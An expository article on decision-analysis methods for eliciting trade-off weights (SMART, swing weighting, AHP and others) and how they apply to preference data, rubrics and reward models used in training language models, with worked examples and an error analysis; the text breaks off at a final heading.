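# Eliciting value trade-offs for AI: what decision analysis found about weighting methods

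## What is a trade-off weight, and where do AI developers need one?

Decision analysis helps people choose by building explicit models of what they want. Much of it deals with choices in which no option is best in every respect. For example, the cheaper of two houses may be smaller, or the faster of two roads may spoil a view. To compare such options, an analyst has to find out how much of one good thing a person would give up for another. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for achieving less on another. A trade-off weight expresses that judgment as a number.

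Decision analysts have several methods of asking for such numbers. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, found that these methods give different weights although they rest on the same theory. AI developers now collect the same kind of judgment, from people and increasingly from AI models, and use it to train language models. They therefore face an old question from decision analysis, which is whether judging one attribute at a time gives more reliable weights than judging whole options. Most of the older evidence comes from people, often students, who were weighing up things like jobs and traffic plans. Applying it to AI responses or AI judges requires further inference.

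### The additive value model

An attribute is one respect in which somebody values the options, such as price or accuracy. The attribute range is the span from the worst to the best level of that attribute among the options under consideration. To combine several attributes into one score, decision analysts usually take a weighted sum, the additive value model:

v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ)

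Here x is an option and xᵢ is its level on attribute i. The function vᵢ converts that level into a value, from 0 for the worst level in the range to 1 for the best. The attribute's weight is wᵢ, and the weights sum to 1. Adding the weighted values is valid only when the rate at which a person would trade one attribute for another does not depend on the level of a third, and sometimes it does.

The functions vᵢ don't have to be straight lines. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, gives the example of a crisis response service scored on how many calls it handles an hour. Going from 80 to 100 calls adds 50 points of value on a 100-point scale, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

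In the formula, a weight is the value of moving an attribute from the worst end of its range to the best, relative to the same move on the other attributes. If two options differ on only one attribute, and one has the best level and the other the worst, all the other terms cancel and the difference in value is wᵢ(1 − 0) = wᵢ. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, likens weights to exchange rates between currencies, since a point of value on one attribute's scale is not worth the same as a point on another's.

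### Why importance means little without a range

People do not usually talk about their priorities in this way. They say that safety matters more than completeness, or that salary comes first. Pöyhönen gives the example of a job-seeker whose most important goal is to maximise salary, but who would still turn down a job that pays 10 Finnish marks more (less than two euros) and is otherwise worse. This is consistent, because when salaries differ by only 10 marks, moving from the lowest to the highest is worth almost nothing, and salary should have a weight near zero. If they differ by thousands, the same person with the same values may well give salary the largest weight.

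"Safety matters more than completeness" has the same defect, because it doesn't specify how much safety is being compared with how much completeness. Morton calls the question of whether saving money or saving lives is more important ill-formed, but says one can answer how much to pay for a safety feature that would save a given number of lives on average.

*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a British government supplement to the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, tells analysts not to derive weights from relative importance alone. Its example is a family choosing a car. Safety may sound like the most important consideration, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it hardly helps the family choose between them and should get a low weight.

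People readily answer questions about bare importance, but Morton regards such questions as meaningless. Pöyhönen infers from these answers that people have some intuitive notion of a weight, though it may not reflect the ranges in the problem before them. Both views lead to much the same problem for anyone using the answers in the formula, because it requires the value of a particular change and the answers may be about something else.

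### A running example

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how to remove mould from a bathroom wall with bleach, and a developer compares several candidate responses. The developer judges them on accuracy, completeness and safety, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For simplicity, value on each criterion rises linearly from the worst level to the best.

| Attribute | Worst level (value 0) | Best level (value 1) | Weight | Response A | Response B |
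|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of factual statements that are correct | 60% | 100% | 0.5 | 100% (1.0) | 80% (0.5) |
| Completeness: useful steps covered, out of ten | 2 | 10 | 0.3 | 6 (0.5) | 8 (0.75) |
| Safety: warnings given, out of five | 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 4 (0.5) | 5 (1.0) |
| Overall value | | | | 0.75 | 0.675 |

Response A scores 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.75. Response B scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.675. A ranks higher with these weights, but if the three attributes had equal weight, B would rank higher, with 0.75 to A's 0.67.

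Safety has a weight of only 0.2 because the candidate responses cover a narrow range of safety. The low weight may look careless, and Morton expects it to puzzle decision makers, imagining one who asks, "how come safety has such a low weight?" Every response includes the gravest warning, never to mix bleach with other cleaners, and the responses differ only in lesser warnings, such as to wear gloves. If one of them had recommended adding ammonia, the range would have been far wider, and a sensible developer would have put most of the weight on safety.

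The table also sets rates of exchange between attributes. One more warning covers half of the safety range, so it adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the score. A loss of 0.1 on accuracy is a fifth of that attribute's range, or 8 percentage points. The developer would therefore let the share of correct statements fall from 100% to 92% in return for one minor warning. Anyone who finds that rate absurd has a reason to change the weights, and the rate would be hard to notice from the weights 0.5 and 0.2 alone.

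### Where AI data carry trade-offs

The commonest form of preference data is a choice between two responses. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score for use in training. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, set out the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model, in which R is the reward:

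P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being chosen, and a response that leads by one unit has a probability of about 73%. Developers estimate R by maximum likelihood, finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Since each response gets a single number, the model cannot represent someone who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

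This procedure contains no explicit weights, but every choice implies something about them. If a labeller follows the additive model and picks A over B in the bleach example, the values in the table imply that 0.5 × w(accuracy) is greater than 0.25 × w(completeness) + 0.5 × w(safety). Each choice gives one inequality, and an analyst could estimate the weights from many choices over responses with known attribute values. However, an ordinary reward model has no list of attributes, so nobody can read the weights off it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Constitutions to Control* that preference data in general has this problem, because the choices merge several considerations into one judgment and hide what drives the reward.

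The labeller sets the weights here, case by case and without stating them, but the developer's instructions also influence them. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A careful labeller could therefore have ranked the same two responses in opposite orders at the two stages.

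Ratings on separate attributes are a second source. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three people rate each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers, at Nvidia, then combined the ratings into one score, 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. Rescaled to sum to 1, those weights are roughly 0.34, 0.42 and 0.24. The researchers chose them without input from the raters, taking the combination that best separated preferred from rejected responses in RewardBench, a test set for reward models. Weights chosen this way express somebody's trade-offs only as far as the benchmark does.

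Coherence in the same dataset is a similar case to the family car example. Newer models had written the responses, and nearly all of them were coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.64 out of 4. The correlation between coherence and overall helpfulness was 0.50, down from 0.63 in an earlier dataset with weaker models. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the shortage of incoherent responses. A correlation is not a weight, but one would expect this drop when an attribute's range shrinks.

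Attribute ratings also need a value function before they can be weighted, because a higher rating is not always better. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) uses an AI judge to score responses on the same five attributes, with instructions that complexity and verbosity describe a response and are not targets to maximise.

Rubrics are the third source, and the only one of the three in which weights regularly appear in writing. A rubric is a list of criteria against which a person or an AI judge checks a response. Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as the sum of each criterion's score times its weight. This is the additive value model again, with criteria in place of attributes. Who supplies the weights varies a good deal.

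In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (an error to avoid). The researchers set the weights for these labels by hand, at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. These weights create a trade-off, intended or not, in which meeting one Important and one Optional criterion earns exactly as much as meeting one Essential criterion.

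*Focal Reward* (2026) also uses a model to set the weights. Before training starts, GPT-4o uses the question and the rubric to give each criterion a weight based on its relevance and importance, with the weights summing to 1. This is a direct importance rating, the kind of question that the British guidance rules out. A yes-or-no criterion ranges from "not met" to "met", but "not met" can cover anything from a small slip to a disaster, and the question and the rubric alone don't show which of these the actual responses will contain.

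Other developers use results to choose weights. *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI agents, fixed the weights of its rubric's dimensions after an ablation study, a set of trial runs that vary one part of a system at a time. Gaebler and colleagues estimated weights from rankings. They had an AI model turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, and used 89 of these in their experiments. Three language models each scored responses on the criteria and ranked the same responses. The researchers fitted weights that predicted the rankings, then deliberately changed some of the weights, for example to shift the political lean of the trained model.

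Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to fixed points altogether. They argue that such points encode how much a criterion ought to count, not how well it separates the responses being compared. A weighted sum illustrates part of this objection, because a criterion that every response meets has no effect on the ranking, however many points it carries. Instead of adding up points, Yazdani and colleagues treat the pattern of verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality.

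### Two meanings of "decomposed"

Decomposed elicitation means asking for attribute scores and weights separately and combining them by a formula. A holistic judgment is a rating of a whole option or a choice between whole options. An analyst may use statistics to infer weights from these judgments. "Decomposed" covers both scoring options on each attribute and stating a weight for each attribute, and the two steps need not go together.

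Wang and colleagues' raters scored each criterion, which is the first step, but were not asked for weights. The language models in Gaebler and colleagues' experiments also scored each criterion, but the weights came from the models' rankings of whole responses. In one variant tested by Gunjal and colleagues, the judge reads the full rubric with its importance labels and then gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10, so it makes a holistic judgment from decomposed instructions. Evidence about how well one step works therefore does not establish how well the other works. People might rate accuracy more consistently than overall quality and still be poor at saying how much weight accuracy should get.

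Some papers use the labels "holistic" and "decomposed" the other way round. In *A Comparison Of Evaluation Techniques For Decision Analysis Involving Large Attribute Sets*, Thompson, Iacovou and Shirland (2006) call dividing 100 points among 20 job attributes "holistic" because the person sees all the attributes at once. In their "decomposed" method, people rank the attributes three at a time, and the weights are calculated from the rankings. Neither group in their experiment judged a whole job. They found the decomposed method more reliable, but this finding compares two ways of asking about attributes, so it isn't evidence against choices between whole options. Their general definition of "decomposed" even includes inferring weights from choices between scenarios, which is how AI developers use holistic judgments.

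## How does each method of eliciting weights work?

Suppose the developer in the bleach example values the three ranges in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and answers every question accurately. Most of the methods below would recover these weights exactly, while SMARTER and the Analytic Hierarchy Process would approximate them. Real people answer less accurately, so it matters what each method requires them to judge.

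### Direct importance rating and point allocation

In the simplest method, the analyst asks "How important is accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 10?", then asks the same question about completeness and safety. The analyst divides each rating by the total. Ratings of 10, 6 and 4 add up to 20, so the weights are 10/20 = 0.5, 6/20 = 0.3 and 4/20 = 0.2.

In point allocation, the person divides a fixed total, typically 100 points, among the attributes. *Unified Bayesian Frameworks for Multi-criteria Decision-making Problems* (Mohammadi, 2022) gives the same formula for turning points into weights, so 50, 30 and 20 points again yield 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Because the total is fixed, the person can give one attribute more points only by taking them from another, whereas with separate ratings, someone who thinks everything is important can give all three attributes a 10, which makes the weights equal.

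Both methods are quick and need one number per attribute. Their main weakness is that the question doesn't mention the range. In *Prioritising Data Items for Business Analytics*, Pape (2020) points out that people may also disagree about what a 5 on a rating scale means.

Leaving out the range could reverse the choice in the bleach example. A developer who thinks of poisonous fumes on hearing "safety" might rate accuracy 10, completeness 6 and safety 10. The weights become 0.385, 0.231 and 0.385, and response B now beats response A by 0.75 to 0.69, although the two responses differ in safety by only one minor warning.

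An analyst can fix the question by including the range of each attribute. In an example from *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual from 2009, a family compares the best and worst toasters on each attribute before dividing 100 points among the attributes. The family gives 30 points to a £12 difference in price and 15 to a small difference in how evenly the toasters brown bread. This is still point allocation, but the points now refer to specific changes in the attributes.

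### SMART

The psychologist Ward Edwards published SMART, the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique, in 1977. The person ranks the attributes, gives the least important one 10 points and then judges the others against it. Our developer ranks safety last. The analyst asks, "If safety is worth 10 points, how many is completeness worth?" and then asks the same about accuracy. The developer answers 15 for completeness and 25 for accuracy. Dividing each score by the total of 50 gives weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for completeness and 0.2 for safety.

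This method takes a ranking and n − 1 numbers for n attributes. The person must be able to judge ratios, such as whether accuracy matters two and a half or four times as much as safety. The other attributes are all scored relative to the bottom one, which can be an awkward unit. If the candidate responses hardly differed in safety, and its proper weight were 0.01, a developer who judged the ratios correctly would have to give accuracy several hundred points.

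Different versions of SMART produce different weights. Mohammadi describes one in which the least important attribute gets 10 points and the most important gets 100. This fixes the ratio between them at 10 to 1, whatever the person's own judgment. Our developer's ratio is 2.5 to 1, which this version cannot represent. Even if completeness got the minimum of 10 points, safety would have a weight of only 10/120, or 0.083, instead of 0.2.

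The original procedure also left the ranges vague. Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, revised it so that the weights refer to attribute ranges, and the added S in SMARTS stands for "swings". Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, kept the 10-point start but changed the question. In their internet experiment, 407 participants ranked the attributes' changes from worst to best level and then compared each change with the lowest-ranked one.

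### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the analyst begins with an imaginary option that is at the worst level of every attribute. In the bleach example, only 60% of this option's statements are correct, and it covers two useful steps and gives three warnings. The analyst asks, "If you could raise one attribute to its best level, which would you choose?" The developer chooses accuracy, so the improvement from 60% to 100% gets 100 points.

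The developer then says which improvement they would choose second, and how much it is worth compared with the first. Going from two steps to ten gets 60 points, and going from three warnings to five gets 40. With the first improvement's 100 points, the total is 200, so the weights are 100/200 = 0.5, 60/200 = 0.3 and 40/200 = 0.2.

Swing weighting takes as many answers as SMART (a ranking and n − 1 numbers) and uses the same arithmetic. However, the reference point is the most valued improvement instead of the least valued one, and the question includes the levels at both ends of each range. The developer therefore judges how much one specified improvement is worth relative to another, which is what the weights in the additive model represent.

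Pape also recommends a simple check on the points. Completeness and safety together have 60 + 40 = 100 points, so the developer should find improving both exactly as valuable as improving accuracy alone. A developer who would much rather improve accuracy either has given the other two too many points or does not value the attributes additively.

The ends of the range don't have to come from the options being compared. Pape asked human resources professionals to imagine an organisation that was average at a certain kind of decision and then joined the top 10%. Because 55 kinds of decision were too many to compare at once, participants compared them within groups and then weighted the groups. On average they spent 10 minutes on the broadest groups, 25 on the processes within those and 30 on the decisions themselves.

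*Multi-criteria analysis* describes a version for teams, which would suit a developer with several people in charge of a rubric. Once the team has agreed on the largest swing, each member privately writes down a weight for another attribute. The members with the highest and lowest weights explain their reasons, the group discusses them, and a few people with a broad view of the problem decide the final weight.

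The options used in swing weighting can be hard to imagine. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, had this problem when they asked an expert about ways to eradicate an invasive crayfish. An outcome that is terrible in all respects but one was unnatural for that problem, so they instead started from a realistic outcome and made one attribute worse at a time.

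The expert didn't have to give exact numbers. The expert chose between guaranteed outcomes and gambles, and these choices implied that a specified increase in ecological harm was between 35% and 60% as bad as a specified loss of feasibility. The researchers carried the resulting set of possible weights through the rest of the analysis. A developer could do something similar by starting from a typical response and asking how bad it would be to lose a warning, or to lose two steps.

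### The trade-off method

The person can say when two options are equally good, instead of putting a number on an improvement. The analyst describes two responses that give the same number of warnings. One covers two of the ten steps and all of its statements are correct, while the other covers all ten steps but 60% of its statements are correct. The developer prefers the more accurate one. The analyst then asks, "How far would its share of correct statements have to fall before you found the two equally good?"

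The developer answers 84%. On the straight-line scale from 60% to 100%, this level has a value of (84 − 60)/40 = 0.6. Two options that are equally good have equal overall values, and safety cancels out, so:

w(accuracy) × 0.6 + w(completeness) × 0 = w(accuracy) × 0 + w(completeness) × 1

This gives w(completeness) = 0.6 × w(accuracy). The developer then compares accuracy with safety in the same way and is indifferent at 76%, which has a value of 0.4, so w(safety) = 0.4 × w(accuracy). Since the weights sum to 1, w(accuracy) × (1 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 1, and the weights are 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for completeness and 0.2 for safety.

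Weighting n attributes takes n − 1 such answers, but the analyst needs to know beforehand which improvement the person values more. If the analyst had kept the accurate response at 100% and tried to improve the other one by adding steps, it would have needed about 15 useful steps, which is more than the maximum of ten. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen explain that ranking the improvements first keeps the adjustment within the range.

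The developer never has to say anything about importance or weights, which is a considerable advantage, but the analyst has to know the value functions before calculating any weights. The answer of 84% implied a ratio of 0.6 only because value rose in a straight line. If the developer cares most about removing the first few errors, so that 76% is already worth 0.6 and 84% is worth 0.8, the same two answers give weights of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. Of the methods that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen compared, this is the only one in which the shape of the value function affects the weights.

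To find the shape, the Government Analysis Function recommends asking which level lies halfway in value between the worst and the best, and then finding the midpoint of each half. That takes three questions per attribute, so our developer would answer nine of these and two trade-off questions, eleven in all.

The adjustable attribute must also be able to take intermediate levels. Accuracy can, but the number of warnings in a response has to be a whole number. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had to ask participants to treat attributes such as job security as continuous, and thought this might be too demanding. Some participants wanted worked examples, especially for the trade-off questions, but the researchers gave none because they feared people would copy the numbers.

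### SMARTER

At the other extreme, Edwards and Barron's SMARTER ("SMART Exploiting Ranks") requires no numbers from the person at all. The developer only ranks the three improvements, putting accuracy first, completeness second and safety third. A formula then supplies the weight of the attribute in position i out of n:

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

For three attributes, the weights are:

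- accuracy: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611
- completeness: (1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.278
- safety: (1/3)/3 = 0.111

Many sets of weights fit the developer's ranking, and they all lie between three extremes: accuracy has all the weight, accuracy and completeness have half each, or all three have a third each. SMARTER's formula averages these extremes, which gives the centre of all the possible sets. This is a reasonable guess if the analyst has no reason to think any set more likely than the others.

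In the bleach example, this guess leaves the choice unchanged, with 0.81 for response A and 0.63 for B, but it changes the rate of exchange between attributes much more. One more warning was worth a loss of 8 percentage points in accuracy with the developer's actual weights, and is worth fewer than 4 with the SMARTER weights. The ratio between the top and bottom weights also grows quickly with the number of attributes. With ten attributes, the formula gives the first a weight of 0.293 and the last 0.01, a ratio of 29 to 1 that nobody has stated.

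Whether that matters depends on what the weights are for. The simulations in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) suggest that weights from ranks are usually a good approximation, but weights from ratio judgments do as well or better.

### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, asked people for more answers than are strictly needed to calculate the weights. They compare every pair of attributes and say which is more important and by how much, usually in words that stand for numbers. In the wording of *Multi-criteria analysis*, "equally important" counts as 1, "moderately more important" as 3, "strongly" as 5, "very strongly" as 7 and "overwhelmingly" as 9, with even numbers for judgments in between.

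Our developer's true ratios are 1.67 for accuracy to completeness, 2.5 for accuracy to safety and 1.5 for completeness to safety. None of these is on the scale. If the developer rounds them up, the answers are 2, 3 and 2, and the analyst enters them in a matrix with the reciprocals below the diagonal:

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Safety | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.540 |
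| Completeness | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.297 |
| Safety | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.163 |

The case of exact ratios shows where the weights come from. If the developer could have given exact ratios, the accuracy row would be 1, 1.67 and 2.5. Multiplying these by the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and adding the products gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, three times the weight of accuracy. Each of the other rows also gives three times the weight of its attribute, so multiplying the matrix A by the list of weights w triples the list: Aw = 3w, or Aw = nw for n attributes.

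The rounded answers are slightly inconsistent, because 2 × 2 is 4 and the developer said 3. No set of weights satisfies Aw = 3w for this matrix. Saaty therefore replaces 3 with an unknown constant λ, solves Aw = λw, and takes the solution with the largest λ, called the principal eigenvector. Here λ is 3.009, and AHP's consistency ratio is based on how far λ exceeds 3.

*Multi-criteria analysis* describes an easier calculation to do by hand, which takes the geometric mean of each row. For three attributes, this is the cube root of the product of the row's entries. The means are 1.817, 1 and 0.550, and dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.540, 0.297 and 0.163. With three attributes the result matches the eigenvector exactly, and with more it is usually very close.

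The developer judges ratios, as in SMART, but in words, so the result depends on the numbers that the analyst attaches to those words. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also tested a "balanced" scale, on which "slightly more important" stands for 1.5 instead of 3 and "strongly more important" for 2.33 instead of 5. With two attributes, the steps on this scale raise the larger weight evenly from 0.5 to 0.9.

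AHP questions don't normally state the range. *Multi-criteria analysis* lists this among the objections to the method, because people give the ratios before anyone has set the scales for measuring the options. An analyst can add the ranges, as Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen did in two of their four versions.

Comparing every pair of n attributes takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Three attributes need three, and the five in HelpSteer2 would need ten, but the 89 criteria in Gaebler and colleagues' experiments would need 3,916. Analysts usually arrange long lists in groups, then compare only the attributes within each group and the groups with each other. This method compares attributes, such as accuracy and safety, whereas the pairwise comparisons that AI developers collect are between whole responses and belong to the next method.

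### Inferring weights from holistic judgments

An analyst can also avoid questions about attributes altogether. Psychologists use the term policy capturing for inferring from a person's judgments of many cases how much each feature counted. Market researchers do much the same in conjoint analysis, usually with product descriptions that they have designed for the purpose. In the bleach example, the question would be "How good is this response overall, from 0 to 100?" Suppose the developer rates four responses, each of which is at one end or the other of every range:

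| Accuracy | Completeness | Safety | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (100%) | Worst (2 steps) | Worst (3 warnings) | 50 |
| Worst (60%) | Best (10 steps) | Worst (3 warnings) | 34 |
| Worst (60%) | Worst (2 steps) | Best (5 warnings) | 26 |
| Best (100%) | Best (10 steps) | Best (5 warnings) | 90 |

The analyst fits the equation

rating = b₀ + b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + b₃v₃ + error

where the v's are the attribute values from 0 to 1 and the b's are the numbers to estimate. With this set of responses, each b is just a difference between two averages. The two accurate responses average 70 and the two inaccurate ones 30, so b₁ = 40. The same calculation gives 24 for completeness and 16 for safety. Dividing each by their total of 80 yields 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

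The analyst has to estimate n + 1 numbers, including b₀, and so needs at least n + 1 ratings. For three attributes, the minimum of four leaves no extra ratings to average out errors. Real ratings fluctuate, so a study would normally collect many more. The person needs no view about weights but must combine all of a response's merits and faults into a single judgment.

The calculation works only if the attributes vary independently. Suppose that every accurate response in the sample also covered ten steps and every inaccurate one covered two. The ratings would give a combined weight of 0.8 for accuracy and completeness, but a split of 0.5 and 0.3 would fit as well as 0.3 and 0.5. In a conjoint study, the researcher can prevent this by choosing which combinations of attributes to show. An AI developer who collects ordinary model responses has less control, since a better model may well write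 responses that are both more accurate and more complete. Leaving an attribute out of the equation causes a similar problem. If the developer also likes a confident tone, and accurate responses tend to sound confident, the weight for accuracy will include some of the value of the tone.

The question doesn't name the ranges, but the analyst still has to use them to interpret the results. If the analyst had entered the attributes in their original units, the estimates would have been 1 rating point per percentage point of accuracy, 3 per step and 8 per warning, and safety would have seemed to matter most. Those figures describe the same preferences, but they are rating points per unit, not trade-off weights.

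When the person chooses between two responses instead of rating them, the analyst replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry model with the weighted sum and estimates the b's from the differences between the responses. The overall size of the b's then depends on how consistently the person chooses, so only their ratios tell the analyst about trade-offs. The analyst also needs more choices than ratings, because a choice shows which response is better but not by how much.

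### Requirements of the methods and their nearest AI counterparts

The resemblances in the last column are loose. In particular, developers who use verbal labels for criteria, unlike AHP users, do not compare every pair.

| Method | What the person must judge | Range in the question? | Answers for n attributes | Main assumption | Closest AI practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct importance rating | How important each attribute is | Not usually | n ratings | The person has the right ranges in mind | GPT-4o's weights for criteria in *Focal Reward* |
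| Point allocation | How to share out a fixed total | Only if the analyst adds it | n numbers, the last fixed by the rest | The same | The same, since those weights must sum to 1 |
| SMART | How many times more each attribute matters than the least important | Not in the original | A ranking and n − 1 numbers | The least important attribute is a usable unit | None close |
| Swing weighting | How much each improvement is worth compared with the most valued one | Yes | A ranking and n − 1 numbers | The person can imagine an option that is worst on everything | None close |
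| Trade-off method | When two options are equally good | Yes | A ranking and n − 1 points of indifference | The analyst knows the value functions | None close |
| SMARTER | The order of the improvements | Yes | One ranking | The centre of the possible weights is a fair guess | OpenAI's instructions on which qualities labellers should put first |
| AHP | How much more important one attribute is than another | Not usually | n(n − 1)/2 comparisons | Words such as "strongly" stand for fixed ratios | Labels such as "Essential", with fixed numbers, in *Rubrics as Rewards* |
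| Regression from holistic judgments | How good each whole option is, or which of two is better | No, but the levels are in the data | At least n + 1 ratings, usually many more | Attributes vary independently, and none is missing | Gaebler and colleagues' weights, fitted to rankings of responses |

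## Are decomposed judgments more reliable than holistic ones?

Decision analysts recommend decomposed elicitation mainly because they expect people to make fewer errors when they judge one thing at a time. Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, reviewed research showing that people who judge holistically tend to neglect some attributes, and that their judgments contain more random error as the number of attributes grows. Decomposition should help with both problems, but it also requires more judgments. To score one response on three attributes, the developer in the bleach example needs three attribute scores and three weights instead of one overall rating, and any of the six could be wrong.

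### Three meanings of "reliable"

Test-retest reliability is how consistently a person gives the same answer when asked again later. Convergent validity is how closely different methods agree on a person's weights or rankings. Accuracy is how close a person's answers come to a right answer established without relying on that person's judgment.

A method can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A labeller who gives every response 50 out of 100 has perfect test-retest reliability, but the scores don't show the developer which responses are better. Someone who always mistakes long answers for complete ones may give the same wrong ranking twice, and by two different methods.

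Accuracy would be the best standard, but it can seldom be measured. *Validation and Error in Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Barron, 1978) repeats two examples from Edwards where a benchmark exists. The diamond trade has a formula for valuing stones by colour, cut, clarity and carats, and banks eventually learn which credit card holders failed to pay. No similar benchmark exists for how many warnings are worth one factual error. Barron adds that where there is a benchmark, nobody needs to elicit the values. Most studies have therefore used the other two standards.

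### The random-error argument

Suppose a response has true values of 0.8 on accuracy, 0.5 on completeness and 0.3 on safety. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its overall value is 0.61. The developer's answers fluctuate around these figures. Call the error in an attribute's score dᵢ, with standard deviation s, and the error in its weight eᵢ, with standard deviation t. Each attribute then contributes

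(wᵢ + eᵢ)(vᵢ + dᵢ) = wᵢvᵢ + wᵢdᵢ + vᵢeᵢ + eᵢdᵢ

to the overall score. The first term on the right is the correct contribution and the other three are errors. If all the errors are independent, their variances add up:

variance of the score = Σ (wᵢ²s² + vᵢ²t² + s²t²)

*Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation* (Cho, 1992) uses the same formula without the last term, which is tiny when the errors are small.

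Let the standard deviation be 0.10 for each attribute score, and also 0.10 for a holistic rating of the whole response. The squared weights add up to 0.38 and the squared values to 0.98, which gives these results:

| Error in each weight (t) | Variance from scores | Variance from weights | Variance from both together | Standard deviation of the decomposed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weights fixed in advance) | 0.0038 | 0 | 0 | 0.062 |
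| 0.05 | 0.0038 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.080 |
| 0.10 | 0.0038 | 0.0098 | 0.0003 | 0.118 |

Decomposition reduces scoring error by averaging it over several attributes, but asking for weights adds a new source of error. The decomposed score is more reliable than the holistic rating when the weight error is 0.05, equally reliable at about 0.078, and less reliable at 0.10.

Cho calculates how large the gain could be if people judge each attribute as precisely as they judge whole options. When the weights are fixed and equal, the decomposed score's standard deviation is 71% of the holistic rating's with two attributes, 58% with three and 50% with four. With fixed but unequal weights the gain is smaller, and it disappears if one attribute has all the weight. If the person also supplies the weights, decomposition can either lower or raise the standard deviation. In Cho's worst case, a score built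 from two attributes has a standard deviation 22% higher than a holistic rating. Cho thinks this case is unlikely because it requires an attribute with no weight, which nobody would list.

Much of the gain comes from asking more questions. If the developer gave three independent holistic ratings of the same response and averaged them, the standard deviation would be 0.10/√3, or 0.058. That is slightly lower than the 0.062 in the table, which assumes perfect weights. When all the ratings have errors of the same size, no set of weights lets three attribute scores beat the average of three holistic ratings. Decomposition therefore needs some other advantage to be more reliable. People may judge a single attribute more precisely than a whole option, which Cho expects because the task is simpler. It may also be hard to get independent holistic ratings from one person, who is likely to remember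 the first when giving the second.

### Errors that move together

The errors in attribute scores are probably not independent either. Psychologists use the term halo effect for a general impression that colours ratings of separate qualities. A labeller who likes the confident style of a response may score it too high on accuracy, completeness and safety alike, and averaging cannot remove an error that all three scores share. If the correlation between any two score errors is ρ, the variance from the scores becomes

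s² × [Σwᵢ² + ρ(1 − Σwᵢ²)]

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 raises this variance from 0.0038 to 0.0069. With a weight error of 0.05, the standard deviation of the overall score then rises from 0.080 to 0.097, leaving almost no advantage over a holistic rating. With a perfect correlation, the standard deviation would be 0.112, and the holistic rating would be better. Cho reports that Armstrong reached a similar conclusion about estimates of quantities. Breaking an estimate into parts helps when the parts are fairly independent and similarly important, and when people have good information about each.

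Errors in the weights, by contrast, partly cancel, because too much weight on one attribute means too little on the others. If three weights sum to 1 and have equally large errors, the correlation between any two errors must be −0.5. For the response in the example, a weight error of 0.10 therefore contributes a variance of 0.0019, instead of the 0.0098 it would contribute if the errors were independent. This lowers the standard deviation of the overall score from 0.118 to 0.077, so the decomposed score is better than the holistic rating after all.

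How much the errors cancel depends on the response. If a response is equally good on every attribute, moving weight from one attribute to another doesn't change its score. If it has the best possible accuracy and the worst possible completeness and safety, the errors don't cancel at all, and the standard deviation of its score is 0.119. Errors in the weights therefore most affect the scores of lopsided responses, which are the ones that require a trade-off.

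All these calculations concern only random error. If a person gives safety the same excessive weight every time, the formula would not reveal the problem.

### What happened when researchers asked twice

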